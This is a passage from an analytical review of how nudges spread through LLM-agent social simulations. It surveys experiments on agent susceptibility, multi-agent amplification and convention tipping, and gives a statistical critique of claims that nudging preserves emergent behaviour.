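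How far a remark spreads depends on whether the agents who hear it act on it, how other agents respond to them, and whether the change lasts. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly with interventions that differ from a nudge.

### One agent and one suggestion

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player sees a list of prizes, each worth a stated number of points, and several baskets with hidden contents. Before choosing a basket, the player can spend two points to learn how many of one prize a basket holds, as often as they like. In some games, the player starts with a suggestion that reveals one of these counts without using any points. For example, the player might learn that basket 6 holds eight A prizes worth 19 points each.

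People chose the suggested basket with a probability of 0.37. All eight models chose it more often, with probabilities from 0.62 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. Following the suggestion can be sensible because the free number is informative. Eight prizes at 19 points make 152, slightly more than the 150 a random basket is worth on average. But the models followed it too readily. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o earned about 171 points per game, the same as people. With an early suggestion, it earned at most 159, while people earned 172.

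Some models are evidently much harder to sway once they have made a choice. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen a basket, the probability of switching was only 0.13 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.15 for o3-mini. For people it was 0.34, almost the same as when the suggestion came earlier, and most of the other models still switched more often than people.

These models are old, but newer ones are also easy to steer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and pasta. In one condition the store preselected one product, and in another it labelled one as highest in customer satisfaction.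 The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the favoured product half the time.

| | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the ratings, but models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so reasoning removed the effect of preselection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the satisfaction label.

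The shopping result probably overstates how easily a remark would sway a simulated student. The shopping agents had no tastes or budget of their own, so even a weak cue could determine which of two packets of pasta they chose, and a good rating is a reasonable basis for that choice. The cue was also still on the screen when they decided. A student like Luffy, whose biography describes him as a procrastinator, has a reason to ignore a reminder.

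When a student has no strong preference, however, the shopping result is a better guide. If Luffy doesn't mind whether he works with Olivia or Saul, he may well choose Olivia after a professor mentions her. The earlier calculation about nudges and student pairs assumed that each nudge works half the time, but agents may almost always follow a remark even when they are free to ignore it. If a nudge works 90% of the time, a single one raises the share of runs that end in pairs from 20% to 92% in one population and from 60% to 96% in another.

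### Two agents who respond to each other

Neither experiment shows what happens when other agents respond to the choice. Ye and colleagues tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets three points, and if both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets none. The agents played ten rounds and could see what happened in earlier rounds.

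The researchers gave each agent a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. They wrote this persona as ordinary sentences, a bulleted list or a small table. In 30 matched pairs of runs, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in sentences and 23.0% when it was a list. Both agents received the reworded persona, so this result does not show a change spreading from one agent to the other.

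The wording changed only slightly, and the drop in cooperation evidently came from the layout. The list turns "stay strategic and competitive" into a separate instruction, but the table contains the same instruction, and agents with the table cooperated about 97% of the time.

To find out how much interaction contributed, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed programs. One copied its opponent's last move, one chose at random, one always cooperated and one always defected. If Δ is the change in the cooperation rate when the persona changes, then

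*S*(fixed) = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|) / 4

is the average size of the change against the four programs, and *S*(pair) = |Δ| is its size when two copies of the model play each other. The amplification is

*A* = *S*(pair) − *S*(fixed).

The value is positive if the rewording had a larger effect when two language models played each other, and negative if it had a smaller one.

| Model | Sentences to list: *S*(fixed) | Sentences to list: *S*(pair) | Sentences to list: *A* | Sentences to table: *A* |
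|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | +0.022 (not significant) |

The GPT-5.2 agents' payoffs suggest how the amplification works. The drops in cooperation and average payoff imply that about 73 in every 100 rounds changed from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, while one-sided defection rose by only about five rounds in 100. An agent that sees its partner defect tends to defect too, and the pair can then get stuck in mutual defection.

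Ye and colleagues don't explain why DeepSeek damped the change. Judging from its payoffs, two DeepSeek agents probably cooperated nearly all the time with either wording, so neither gave the other a reason to retaliate. Among 600 choices, the list produced about eight more defections than the sentences did, and mutual defection did not become more common. On average, the wording made more difference against the four fixed programs.

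The last column shows that GPT-5.2, like DeepSeek, can damp the effect of a rewording, although it can also amplify the effect of a different one. When the persona changed from sentences to a table, GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by an average of 59 percentage points against the fixed programs but by only one point against its own copy.

The full results also include changes to the description of the game and the format of the agents' memory. In the 48 comparisons, interaction amplified the effect of the change in 9, damped it in 15, and made no detectable difference in 24. These counts are only a rough guide, because the comparisons overlap and the researchers did not adjust the confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. Still, the results give no reason to expect that interaction will usually amplify the effect of a small change.

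### The echo chamber

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, active agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers again changed only the layout of the personas, this time from a list to prose.

GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but they interacted with the same person in only 55.1%. The second figure exaggerates the difference, because two decisions without a target count as a mismatch. With the prose personas, agents engaged more often with people who held other opinions. The network's assortativity, which is 1 when agents interact only with those who share their opinion and 0 when opinion makes no difference, was 0.194 lower by the end.

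A monitor that counted posts and replies would have missed this effect, because the agents took the same actions toward different targets. The effect was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.035, and not significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Both experiments altered personas, so they don't directly show how far a nudge spreads. The agents received the altered persona every time they acted, as with the prompt instructions in the PIMMUR reproductions, whereas Robin makes the remark only once.

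### Changing one word in a discussion

Two studies of agent committees come closer to testing a single intervention. In the first, *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The team removed all randomness, so repeating a run reproduced it exactly. They then reworded or reformatted the question without changing its meaning. The discussions diverged, and in many of the 12 scenarios some versions of the question led to a different decision. The decision often depended less on the wording when the agents gave their judgments without discussion.

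The committee's design affected how quickly runs drifted apart. The team repeated the same discussion with identical wording, using commercial models, and measured the distance between the runs' average preferences. Their published growth rates imply that this distance grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all the agents used one model and had no roles, 2.5-fold when they used one model and had roles, and fivefold when they used different models and had no roles. Agents in a simulated class have roles, so a small difference may grow faster there than in a discussion without them. In all four scenarios tested, runs drifted apart more slowly when agents saw only the last three arguments instead of the last 15.

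The reworded question stayed in the agents' context throughout. In a later study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) shifted a model's internal state only while it was choosing one token, then let it continue as normal. The model always picked the token with the highest score. When the top two tokens had similar scores, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, though an eighth of the 5,120 were controls with no shift. It never changed in 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead.

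They then selected 15 runs in which the text had changed and let the committee finish its discussion. The text still differed in all 15. In four, the agents' preferences or decision changed, and three of those ended with a different final decision. The 16 runs they replayed without a change were identical to the original.

This is the best evidence on what one brief change can do. Its effects can last for the rest of the run and alter the outcome, but in 11 of the 15 cases it changed only what the agents said. The researchers selected these runs because the text had already changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often small changes matter. The agents also ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

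A nudge is a whole sentence that the students are supposed to act on, so it should have more effect than a changed token. But the text of an ordinary run also varies by chance, so a comparison with null branches should be based on outcomes rather than wording.

### When a disturbance fades

Some disturbances fade as agents pass them on. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) arranged agents in layers of five, where each layer read the previous layer's answers. They pushed the first layer to endorse or reject a human value and left the later layers alone. The study's 56 values include self-discipline and detachment.

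They describe an agent's susceptibility by a number β. If the answers that an agent reads shift by one point on average, its own answer shifts by about β points. In a simple model where each layer passes on a share β of the disturbance, the share left after *n* layers is β^*n*. The team tracked three values with different susceptibilities:

| β | Left after 1 layer | Left after 3 layers | Left after 5 layers |
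|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.59 | 59% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.28 | 28% | 2% | 0.2% |

The percentages come from the simple model, but the experiment showed the same pattern. The disturbance persisted for the most susceptible value and faded within the first few layers for the least susceptible. β also varied with the language model behind the agents, from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, averaged over 56 values. Telling agents to be open to others' views generally raised β, so a designer who adds an easily influenced student to the class also makes it easier for nudges to spread.

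A disturbance had less effect when the agent that received it also heard from many undisturbed agents. By the same logic, Robin's remark should fade sooner when students have plenty of other things to talk about. But the agents in this experiment saw only the previous layer's answers, whereas a GPTeam student who heard Robin directly can remember the remark long after everyone has stopped discussing it.

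Some of the spread may also be invisible in the conversation. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that many changes of belief never appeared in the agents' messages. If Olivia changes her mind about Saul but never says so, a monitor that reads only her messages will underestimate how far a remark has spread.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Research on conventions examines whether a few agents can change an entire population. It often uses the naming game, in which two agents meet and each proposes a name for the same thing. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent meetings and uses them to guess what the next partner will say. A shared name can emerge even though nobody tells the agents to agree as a group.

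Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, showed that language-model agents form conventions this way. They then added a committed minority, a group of agents that always proposed a different name whatever the others said. Once this minority was large enough, the whole population adopted its name. The share required was between 2% and 67%, depending on the model, compared with about 25% in experiments with people.

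The minority's position also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours in a network. Calling a language model for every interaction would have been too expensive, so they used probability tables that earlier researchers had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. They ran the simulation 200 times for each minority size. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

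| Where the committed agents are | Median critical fraction, some agents with very many neighbours | Median critical fraction, most agents with similar numbers |
|---|---|---|
| At the best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| At random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| At the least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Some conventions took far fewer committed agents to overturn than these medians. In six of the nine cases where the existing name was the one Llama populations did not favour, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough. In 15 other settings, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. A researcher who ran those settings only with committed agents would have wrongly attributed the collapse to those agents.

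At the other extreme, 27 settings required at least 95% of the agents to be committed. These differences suggest that an intervention spreads most easily when it pushes agents towards something the model already tends to produce. If a model tends to portray students as conscientious, a reminder about homework may spread easily through the class, while a suggestion to skip it may not spread at all.

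### From a committed agent to a single remark

A committed agent repeats its position at every meeting and never changes it. In the uneven network, a typical well-connected agent took part in about 13 meetings per round, compared with one for a typical poorly connected agent. Much of a committed agent's influence therefore comes from repetition, which a nudge lacks.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) shows how a persistent minority can change a population's convention in a simulation without language models. Each ordinary agent adopts the behaviour it has seen most often among its neighbours over a set number of past steps, while the committed minority never changes its behaviour. In many configurations, the minority eventually converted everyone, and the main question was how long this took. Longer memories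 slowed the conversion because agents were still counting their past observations of the old convention.

A simplified version of this rule shows why a single remark can have less effect than a committed neighbour. Suppose an agent follows the majority of the last five opinions it has heard, and all five favoured working alone. One remark in favour of working together makes the count four to one, so the agent doesn't change. After five more opinions, the remark has dropped out of its memory. A committed neighbour who supplies three of every five opinions would change the agent's behaviour and keep it changed. But if the count had been three to two for working alone, a single remark that replaced one of the three would have changed the agent's behaviour.

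How much a remark influences language-model agents depends on more than how many of them agree with it. If the model rates Robin's remark about a deadline as important, GPTeam may retrieve it whenever homework comes up, so it acts more like a line in the students' personas. A comment on the weather would probably lose its influence over time.

Repeated nudges, such as the five redundant ones among AgentDynEx's 17, are also closer to a committed minority than a single nudge is. If the system makes Robin repeat the same request every minute, he becomes a committed minority of one. In a room with three students, he is a quarter of the population, although thresholds from populations of 10,000 agents who meet in pairs don't transfer directly to four agents who all hear each other.

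### When a single remark should matter most

A remark should have the most influence when an agent is close to a decision that could go either way. The committee experiment supports this for single tokens, and the five-opinion example shows it for a simple rule. A prom student torn between two partners is in this position. Unfortunately, a run stalled in deliberation may contain many such students, so the outcome may be easiest to change just when a monitor intervenes.

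Remarks at the start of a run should also matter more than later ones, because the agents have no habits yet and few memories to weigh against them. In the basket game, several models followed early suggestions far more often than late ones, which gives this some support. But the effect of an early remark also has more time to fade, so it won't necessarily last longer.

How far a remark spreads also depends on who makes it. A professor's remark reaches the whole room, and students have good reason to take it seriously, while the same remark from Saul might reach only one friend. If either remark would restart the run, having Saul ask whether there is any homework is the smaller intervention, even though each is a single remark.

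Finally, some remarks lead to actions that are hard to reverse. If a remark prompts George to ask Alice to the prom and she accepts, Bob has to find someone else. The effect remains even if the couple forgets the remark, because the other students have already changed their plans.

A large effect is sometimes appropriate. When Robin announces an assignment, everyone should start behaving differently. An effect is a concern when the repair didn't need it, such as two students becoming partners because Robin happened to address them together. The instruction to choose the least disruptive repair should therefore take account of who speaks, when, and which open questions the remark might settle, because the length of a remark is a poor guide to how disruptive it will be.

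None of these experiments measured a nudge like AgentDynEx's. They altered personas, product pages, internal states and the commitment of whole groups, but did not insert one remark into a simulated social world and follow it from agent to agent. There is even less evidence about AgentDynEx's other intervention, moving an agent to a new location. Shymanski and colleagues found that a committed minority needed fewer members when its agents could move around, but those agents carried the same message everywhere and never changed their minds. It is unknown how far the effects spread when an ordinary student like Taylor enters a room he had been avoiding.

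## Does the evidence show that emergent behaviour was preserved?

The third point of dispute is whether emergent behaviour survives nudging. If the students hand in their homework only because the professor keeps asking for it, the run reaches its milestones but no longer shows how students behave. No experiment has traced a single nudge from agent to agent, but researchers can compare whole runs with and without nudges. Ma and colleagues report that nudging helped runs progress "without reducing the presence" of notable dynamics.

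Their evidence comes from the same 42 runs as the milestone scores. Three of the authors examined every completed milestone and decided whether at least one notable dynamic had occurred in it. A run that completed three milestones, two of them with a notable dynamic, scored 2/3. The totals over the seven scenarios were:

| Configuration | No nudging | Automatic nudging | Manual nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
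| Original | 3/5 (60%) | 11/17 (65%) | 14/21 (67%) |
| Repaired by holistic reflection | 5/8 (63%) | 13/19 (68%) | 22/34 (65%) |

All six percentages lie between 60% and 68%, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, showed no significant differences. Pooling the conditions gives 8 of 13 milestones (62%) without nudging and 60 of 91 (66%) with it. This is weak evidence in nudging's favour, because the comparison includes only 13 milestones without it.

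### What thirteen milestones can show

A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The usual textbook interval assumes a large sample, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model evaluations, argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval copes better with small samples. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, it is

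(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 of 13, the interval runs from about 36% to 82%. For 60 of 91, it runs from 56% to 75%.

The second interval supports the modest claim that notable dynamics remain common in nudged runs. Showing that nudging did not reduce them requires both intervals, and the first is very wide. Combining the two gives a 95% interval for the difference, from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 32.

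The lack of a significant difference does little to show that emergent behaviour was preserved. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a high p-value can never count as evidence for the absence of an effect, although researchers treat it that way in around half of scientific papers. The appropriate tool is an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter. The data rule out a difference of that size if the 90% interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

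The claim is that nudging did not reduce notable dynamics, so the data need only rule out a fall. The 90% interval for the difference extends to a fall of 16 points, so a researcher who would worry about a fall of 10 points cannot conclude that nudging is harmless.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting such harm. If nudging lowered the rate from 65% to 50%, a comparison of 13 untouched milestones with 91 nudged ones would reach significance only about one time in six. With so few untouched milestones, even an unlimited number of nudged ones would raise that chance only to about 18%.

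### How many milestones would be enough

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of observations needed in each group:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 65% to 50%, this gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2275 + 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 167.

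*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for a rise from 50% to 65%. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives 170. By either calculation, the experiment would have needed about 13 times as many untouched milestones as it had.

The 14 untouched runs completed 13 milestones between them. At that rate, collecting 170 milestones would take about 183 runs, or 76 hours of running time. The real number is probably higher, because the published scores seem to be the best of three attempts.

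These calculations also assume that the milestones are independent, which they are not. Milestones in the same run share the same agents and memories, so a feud that begins during the first can produce notable dynamics in the next four. To allow for this, Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and ICC measures how alike observations within a cluster are. The nudged runs completed 3.25 milestones on average. With an ICC of 0.2, which is an invented figure, the nudged group would need about 247 milestones instead of 170.

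Runs of the same scenario resemble each other too. Regrouping the scores by scenario shows how much this could matter:

| Scenario | Without nudging | With nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Debate competition | 1/1 | 9/15 |
| Practice schedule for a sports team | 2/3 | 8/11 |
| Planning a trip with friends | 0/0 | 7/12 |
| School election | 3/3 | 8/13 |
| Roommates sharing chores | 0/2 | 10/15 |
| Group project at school | 0/2 | 6/10 |
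| Choosing partners for assignments | 2/2 | 12/15 |

The untouched runs did better than the nudged runs in three scenarios and worse in three, and the trip scenario allows no comparison. Four of the five untouched milestones without a notable dynamic came from the roommates and group project scenarios. Without those two scenarios, 8 of 9 untouched milestones and 44 of 66 nudged ones would have a notable dynamic, and nudging would look harmful. The two scenarios should still be included, because choosing scenarios by their results can easily create a difference. But a different set of seven scenarios could easily have led to a different conclusion.

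*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how groups of agents lose their diversity of opinion, handles this more carefully. It groups its 468 runs into 36 units, one for each combination of model, topic and random seed, and resamples whole units to calculate confidence intervals. According to the paper, these intervals are probably still somewhat too narrow because the seeds are not independent.

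### Changes that leave the score the same

Even a much larger experiment using the same score would show only whether something unscripted happened during each milestone. One late submission counts as much as an afternoon of cheating, betrayal and reconciliation. If prom students sometimes act as wingmen and sometimes sabotage each other without nudges, but always act as wingmen with them, both groups can get the same score.

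A yes-or-no score for emergence can also stay the same when the outcome changes. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name with every model tested, so this score would be perfect throughout. The researchers repeated the experiment up to 40 times per model, which showed how often each name won. When the names came from a pool of ten letters, several could win, though some won much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they consistently settled on "A", so the result was practically certain in advance, but the score would be the same.

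Relationships can shift in the same way. In Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, rewording the personas barely changed the kinds of action agents took but often changed whom they addressed. If a nudge leads Luffy to copy from Olivia instead of Saul, there is still one case of cheating, but the class may develop different friendships.

The score also doesn't show when a notable dynamic occurred, only that it occurred at some point during a milestone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) illustrates how much timing can matter. In 50 runs of a market with competing AI providers, one company's final share ranged from 7% to 81%. It finished at 7% in one of the five runs where it had a critical incident in round 7, before it had built up a large share. In the eight runs where its first critical incident came in round 20 or later, it finished with between 32% and 73%. The 50 runs contain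 only ten different histories of incidents, so they don't give reliable frequencies, but a nudge that only brings an event forward might still change how a run ends.

The definition of a notable dynamic is also a problem. It excludes behaviour that the configuration dictates, but a nudge is not part of the configuration. If AgentDynEx has the professor help students settle their pairs, that help could count as a notable dynamic even though the system caused it. Ma and colleagues don't explain whether they excluded such cases. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the general point that a pattern in a simulation does not identify the rule that produced it, and therefore tests candidate rules by intervening on them.

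The judges may also have influenced the scores. They had helped to build the system, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed or any attempt to hide which runs had received nudges. Taillandier and colleagues warn of a "fluency fallacy", in which people mistake well-written text for valid behaviour. They recommend judging agents by records of what they did, such as transfers, movements and votes, without the accompanying explanations. That would help with the prom couples, but much of what counts as a notable dynamic is conversation, which such records would leave out.

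### The case for a simple score

Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow measure. They first wanted to know whether nudging could repair failed runs without flattening emergent behaviour, and left measuring the full quality or realism of that behaviour for later. They therefore focused on two observable outcomes, milestones and the presence of notable dynamics. No standard measure existed, people with the right expertise were hard to find outside the team, and the team expected a yes-or-no decision to be clear-cut.

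Yes-or-no judgments are a reasonable way to start because other researchers can repeat them more easily than ratings of how rich or lifelike a conversation was. The score could also have revealed a serious failure. If nudging had made the students only carry out the professor's requests, the judges would have been unlikely to find notable dynamics in 60 of 91 milestones.

Nudged runs also contained more notable dynamics in total. All 28 had at least one milestone with a notable dynamic, compared with 7 of the 14 untouched runs, largely because nudged runs completed more milestones. If every milestone had the same 65% chance of containing a notable dynamic, we would expect about 26 of the nudged runs and 7 or 8 of the untouched runs to have at least one. A teaching assistant who wants an interesting classroom to practise on still benefits from the extra dynamics.

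The paper claims more than this evidence supports. Its results section describes the nudged simulations as having "better dynamics", then reports that the differences were not significant. The paper concludes that nudging with reflection improves the mechanics "without flattening dynamics". It would be more accurate to say that notable dynamics remained common and that the experiment was too small to detect a moderate loss.

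Ma and colleagues accept that future work needs broader measures, including stability and agreement with real-world data. They also suggest evaluating nudging as a way to make repeated runs more consistent, which could conflict with preserving emergent behaviour. If ten simulated proms end in ten different ways without nudging but all end the same way with it, the simulation has become more consistent, but a researcher studying what could happen no longer sees most of the possible outcomes.

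### Which runs can be compared?

The score counts only what happens during completed milestones, so the three of 14 untouched runs that completed none contribute nothing. For example, a quarrel that keeps the class from reaching its first milestone doesn't count. In the earlier study of 28 untouched runs, more than half of the failed runs contained notable dynamics. Comparing the scores of untouched and nudged runs also means comparing different stages of the story, because no untouched run got past its second milestone, while many nudged runs reached the fourth or fifth.

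Keeping only complete runs would not solve this. The few classes that finish without help are unusual, perhaps because the professor remembered every announcement or the students were especially decisive. Nudged runs that finish include more ordinary classes, but the nudges have altered them.

Comparing only the runs that finish can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 classes would finish without help and the other 80 finish only with nudges. Quarrels break out in 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, with or without nudges. If no classes are nudged, only the first group finishes, and 70% of finished runs have quarrels. If all are nudged, both groups finish, and the rate is 46%. Nudging appears to suppress quarrels, but the rate fell only because the calmer classes also finished.

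The same selection can hide real harm. Suppose instead that the 20 classes that finish without nudging quarrel 40% of the time when left alone and 20% when nudged, while the other 80, which finish only when nudged, quarrel 45% of the time. The quarrel rate among finished runs is then 40% with or without nudging, even though nudging halved the rate in the 20 classes that didn't need it.

Medical statisticians call this problem "truncation by death". A trial may measure patients' quality of life after a year, but that outcome is undefined for patients who have died. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) says it is unfair to compare the survivors in each group directly. Even in a randomised trial, an effective treatment keeps some very ill patients alive, and their poor health lowers the treated group's average.

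*Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) explains the standard solution, which restricts the comparison to patients who would survive either way. If *Y*¹ and *Y*⁰ are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and *S*¹ and *S*⁰ are 1 if the patient would survive in each case, the effect is

E[*Y*¹ − *Y*⁰ | *S*¹ = 1, *S*⁰ = 1].

Doctors can't tell who belongs to this group without strong assumptions, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't. But researchers who run simulations can branch the same run, find the starting points from which most untouched branches finish, and compare behaviour there.

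Unfortunately, those runs need nudging least. If a class never receives its homework without a nudge, researchers have no response without a nudge to compare with the nudged one. For such classes, they can still compare things that every run has, finished or not, such as who talked to whom in the first 15 minutes.

### Measuring what changed

A better test would look at many runs together. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* argues that researchers should describe the variation between runs rather than just report an average. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared average behaviour with a human benchmark, but fewer checked the variance. Those that did usually found less diversity among the agents than among people.

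Suppose that four students have to form two pairs, which they can do in three ways. These numbers are invented:

| | First pairing | Second pairing | Third pairing | Chance that two runs end differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 untouched runs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 69% |
| 30 nudged runs | 24 | 3 | 3 | 35% |

Every run ends with two pairs, and every run could contain a notable dynamic. The last column shows that the nudged runs are much less varied. This number would not show whether the favourite pairing had changed, so the researcher should also publish the whole distribution.

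A high score for closeness to an average can hide a loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues scored language-model simulations by how close their outcomes came to the average of ten runs of an older, rule-based simulation. They also scored the ten rule-based runs themselves, to see how closely runs agree when they differ only by chance. In one task, a game in which players win by making the less popular choice, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 came closer to the average than the rule-based runs did. If nudged runs came closer to the average of untouched runs than the untouched runs themselves did, that would be a sign of lost variety.

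Within a run, Taillandier and colleagues propose tracking diversity with a homogenization index:

DHI(*t*) = 1 − Var(*X*ₜ)/Var(*X*₀),

where *X* is a measurable attitude or choice, such as how strict each student thinks the late policy should be. The index is 0 while the agents differ as much as they did at the start and reaches 1 when they all agree. A rise is not necessarily harmful, since students may simply persuade each other, so the index is useful mainly for comparing nudged runs with untouched ones.

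For relationships, the best study to follow is *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. The agents had no assigned goals and could contact anyone through a public feed, private messages or group chats. In all ten runs, contact was broad at first, then narrowed to a few lasting pairs, defined as two agents in contact for at least seven consecutive hours.

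They also checked whether the same pairs formed again. Pairs that recurred in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected from how many lasting partners each agent had. Most other measurements were repeatable too, with 32 of 37 meeting the team's criterion for stability. These included how strongly the network divided into communities and how often agents returned private messages. A researcher could therefore make a small change to such a world and see whether the same friendships still form and the network keeps its structure.

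The study by Alisch and colleagues also suggests how moving an agent could do lasting damage. Pairs whose first conversations expressed strong and similar emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting pairs, while some mismatched pairs were 0.69 times as likely. If a nudge brings two students together for the first time in the middle of an argument, it may keep them from becoming friends. This is speculative, since they observed first conversations and did not manipulate them.

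These methods need a lot of data. The team could not detect recurring pairs with five runs, and established them for only one combination of model and personas. A class of four is too small to divide into meaningful communities, though a table of who spoke to whom would still work.

### Testing for preservation

The prom would make a good test because its outcome is easy to record and can vary a lot. Seven students can form three couples in 105 ways, so comparing how often each of the 21 possible couples forms would be better than comparing complete outcomes. Recording the time of the first agreement, the number of broken promises and who spoke to whom would cover much of what the present score doesn't measure.

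The researcher would compare several nudged branches with several null branches from each saved point where the monitor reports a stall. It is encouraging if the nudged branches differ from the null branches no more than the null branches differ from each other, but the researcher still needs an equivalence test to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

Nudging should reduce the number of runs that end with no couples, since that is its purpose. The researcher should report this effect separately, then compare the couples in nudged and untouched branches, using only starting points from which the untouched branches usually produce couples. People who judge the conversations should not know which branches received nudges. This is easy to arrange, because GPTeam records an inserted remark like any other.

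The hardest decision is how much change to tolerate. Taillandier and colleagues suggest basing the limit for equivalence tests on the normal variation between seeds. A drawback is that the more erratic a simulation is, the more a nudge can change it and still pass. Halsey instead bases the limit on the smallest difference that would matter, which depends on the research question. For example, someone studying cheating might accept a large change in where students sit but only a small one in how many cheat.

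A strict limit is expensive. Suppose that 65% of untouched runs contain a broken promise and the researcher wants to rule out a fall of more than 10 points. If nudging really has no effect, an 80% chance of showing this takes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 281

independent runs in each group, or about 117 hours of running time per group at 25 minutes each. Branches from the same saved point resemble one another, so a test that uses them would need more. Relaxing the limit to 15 points would reduce the number to about 125.
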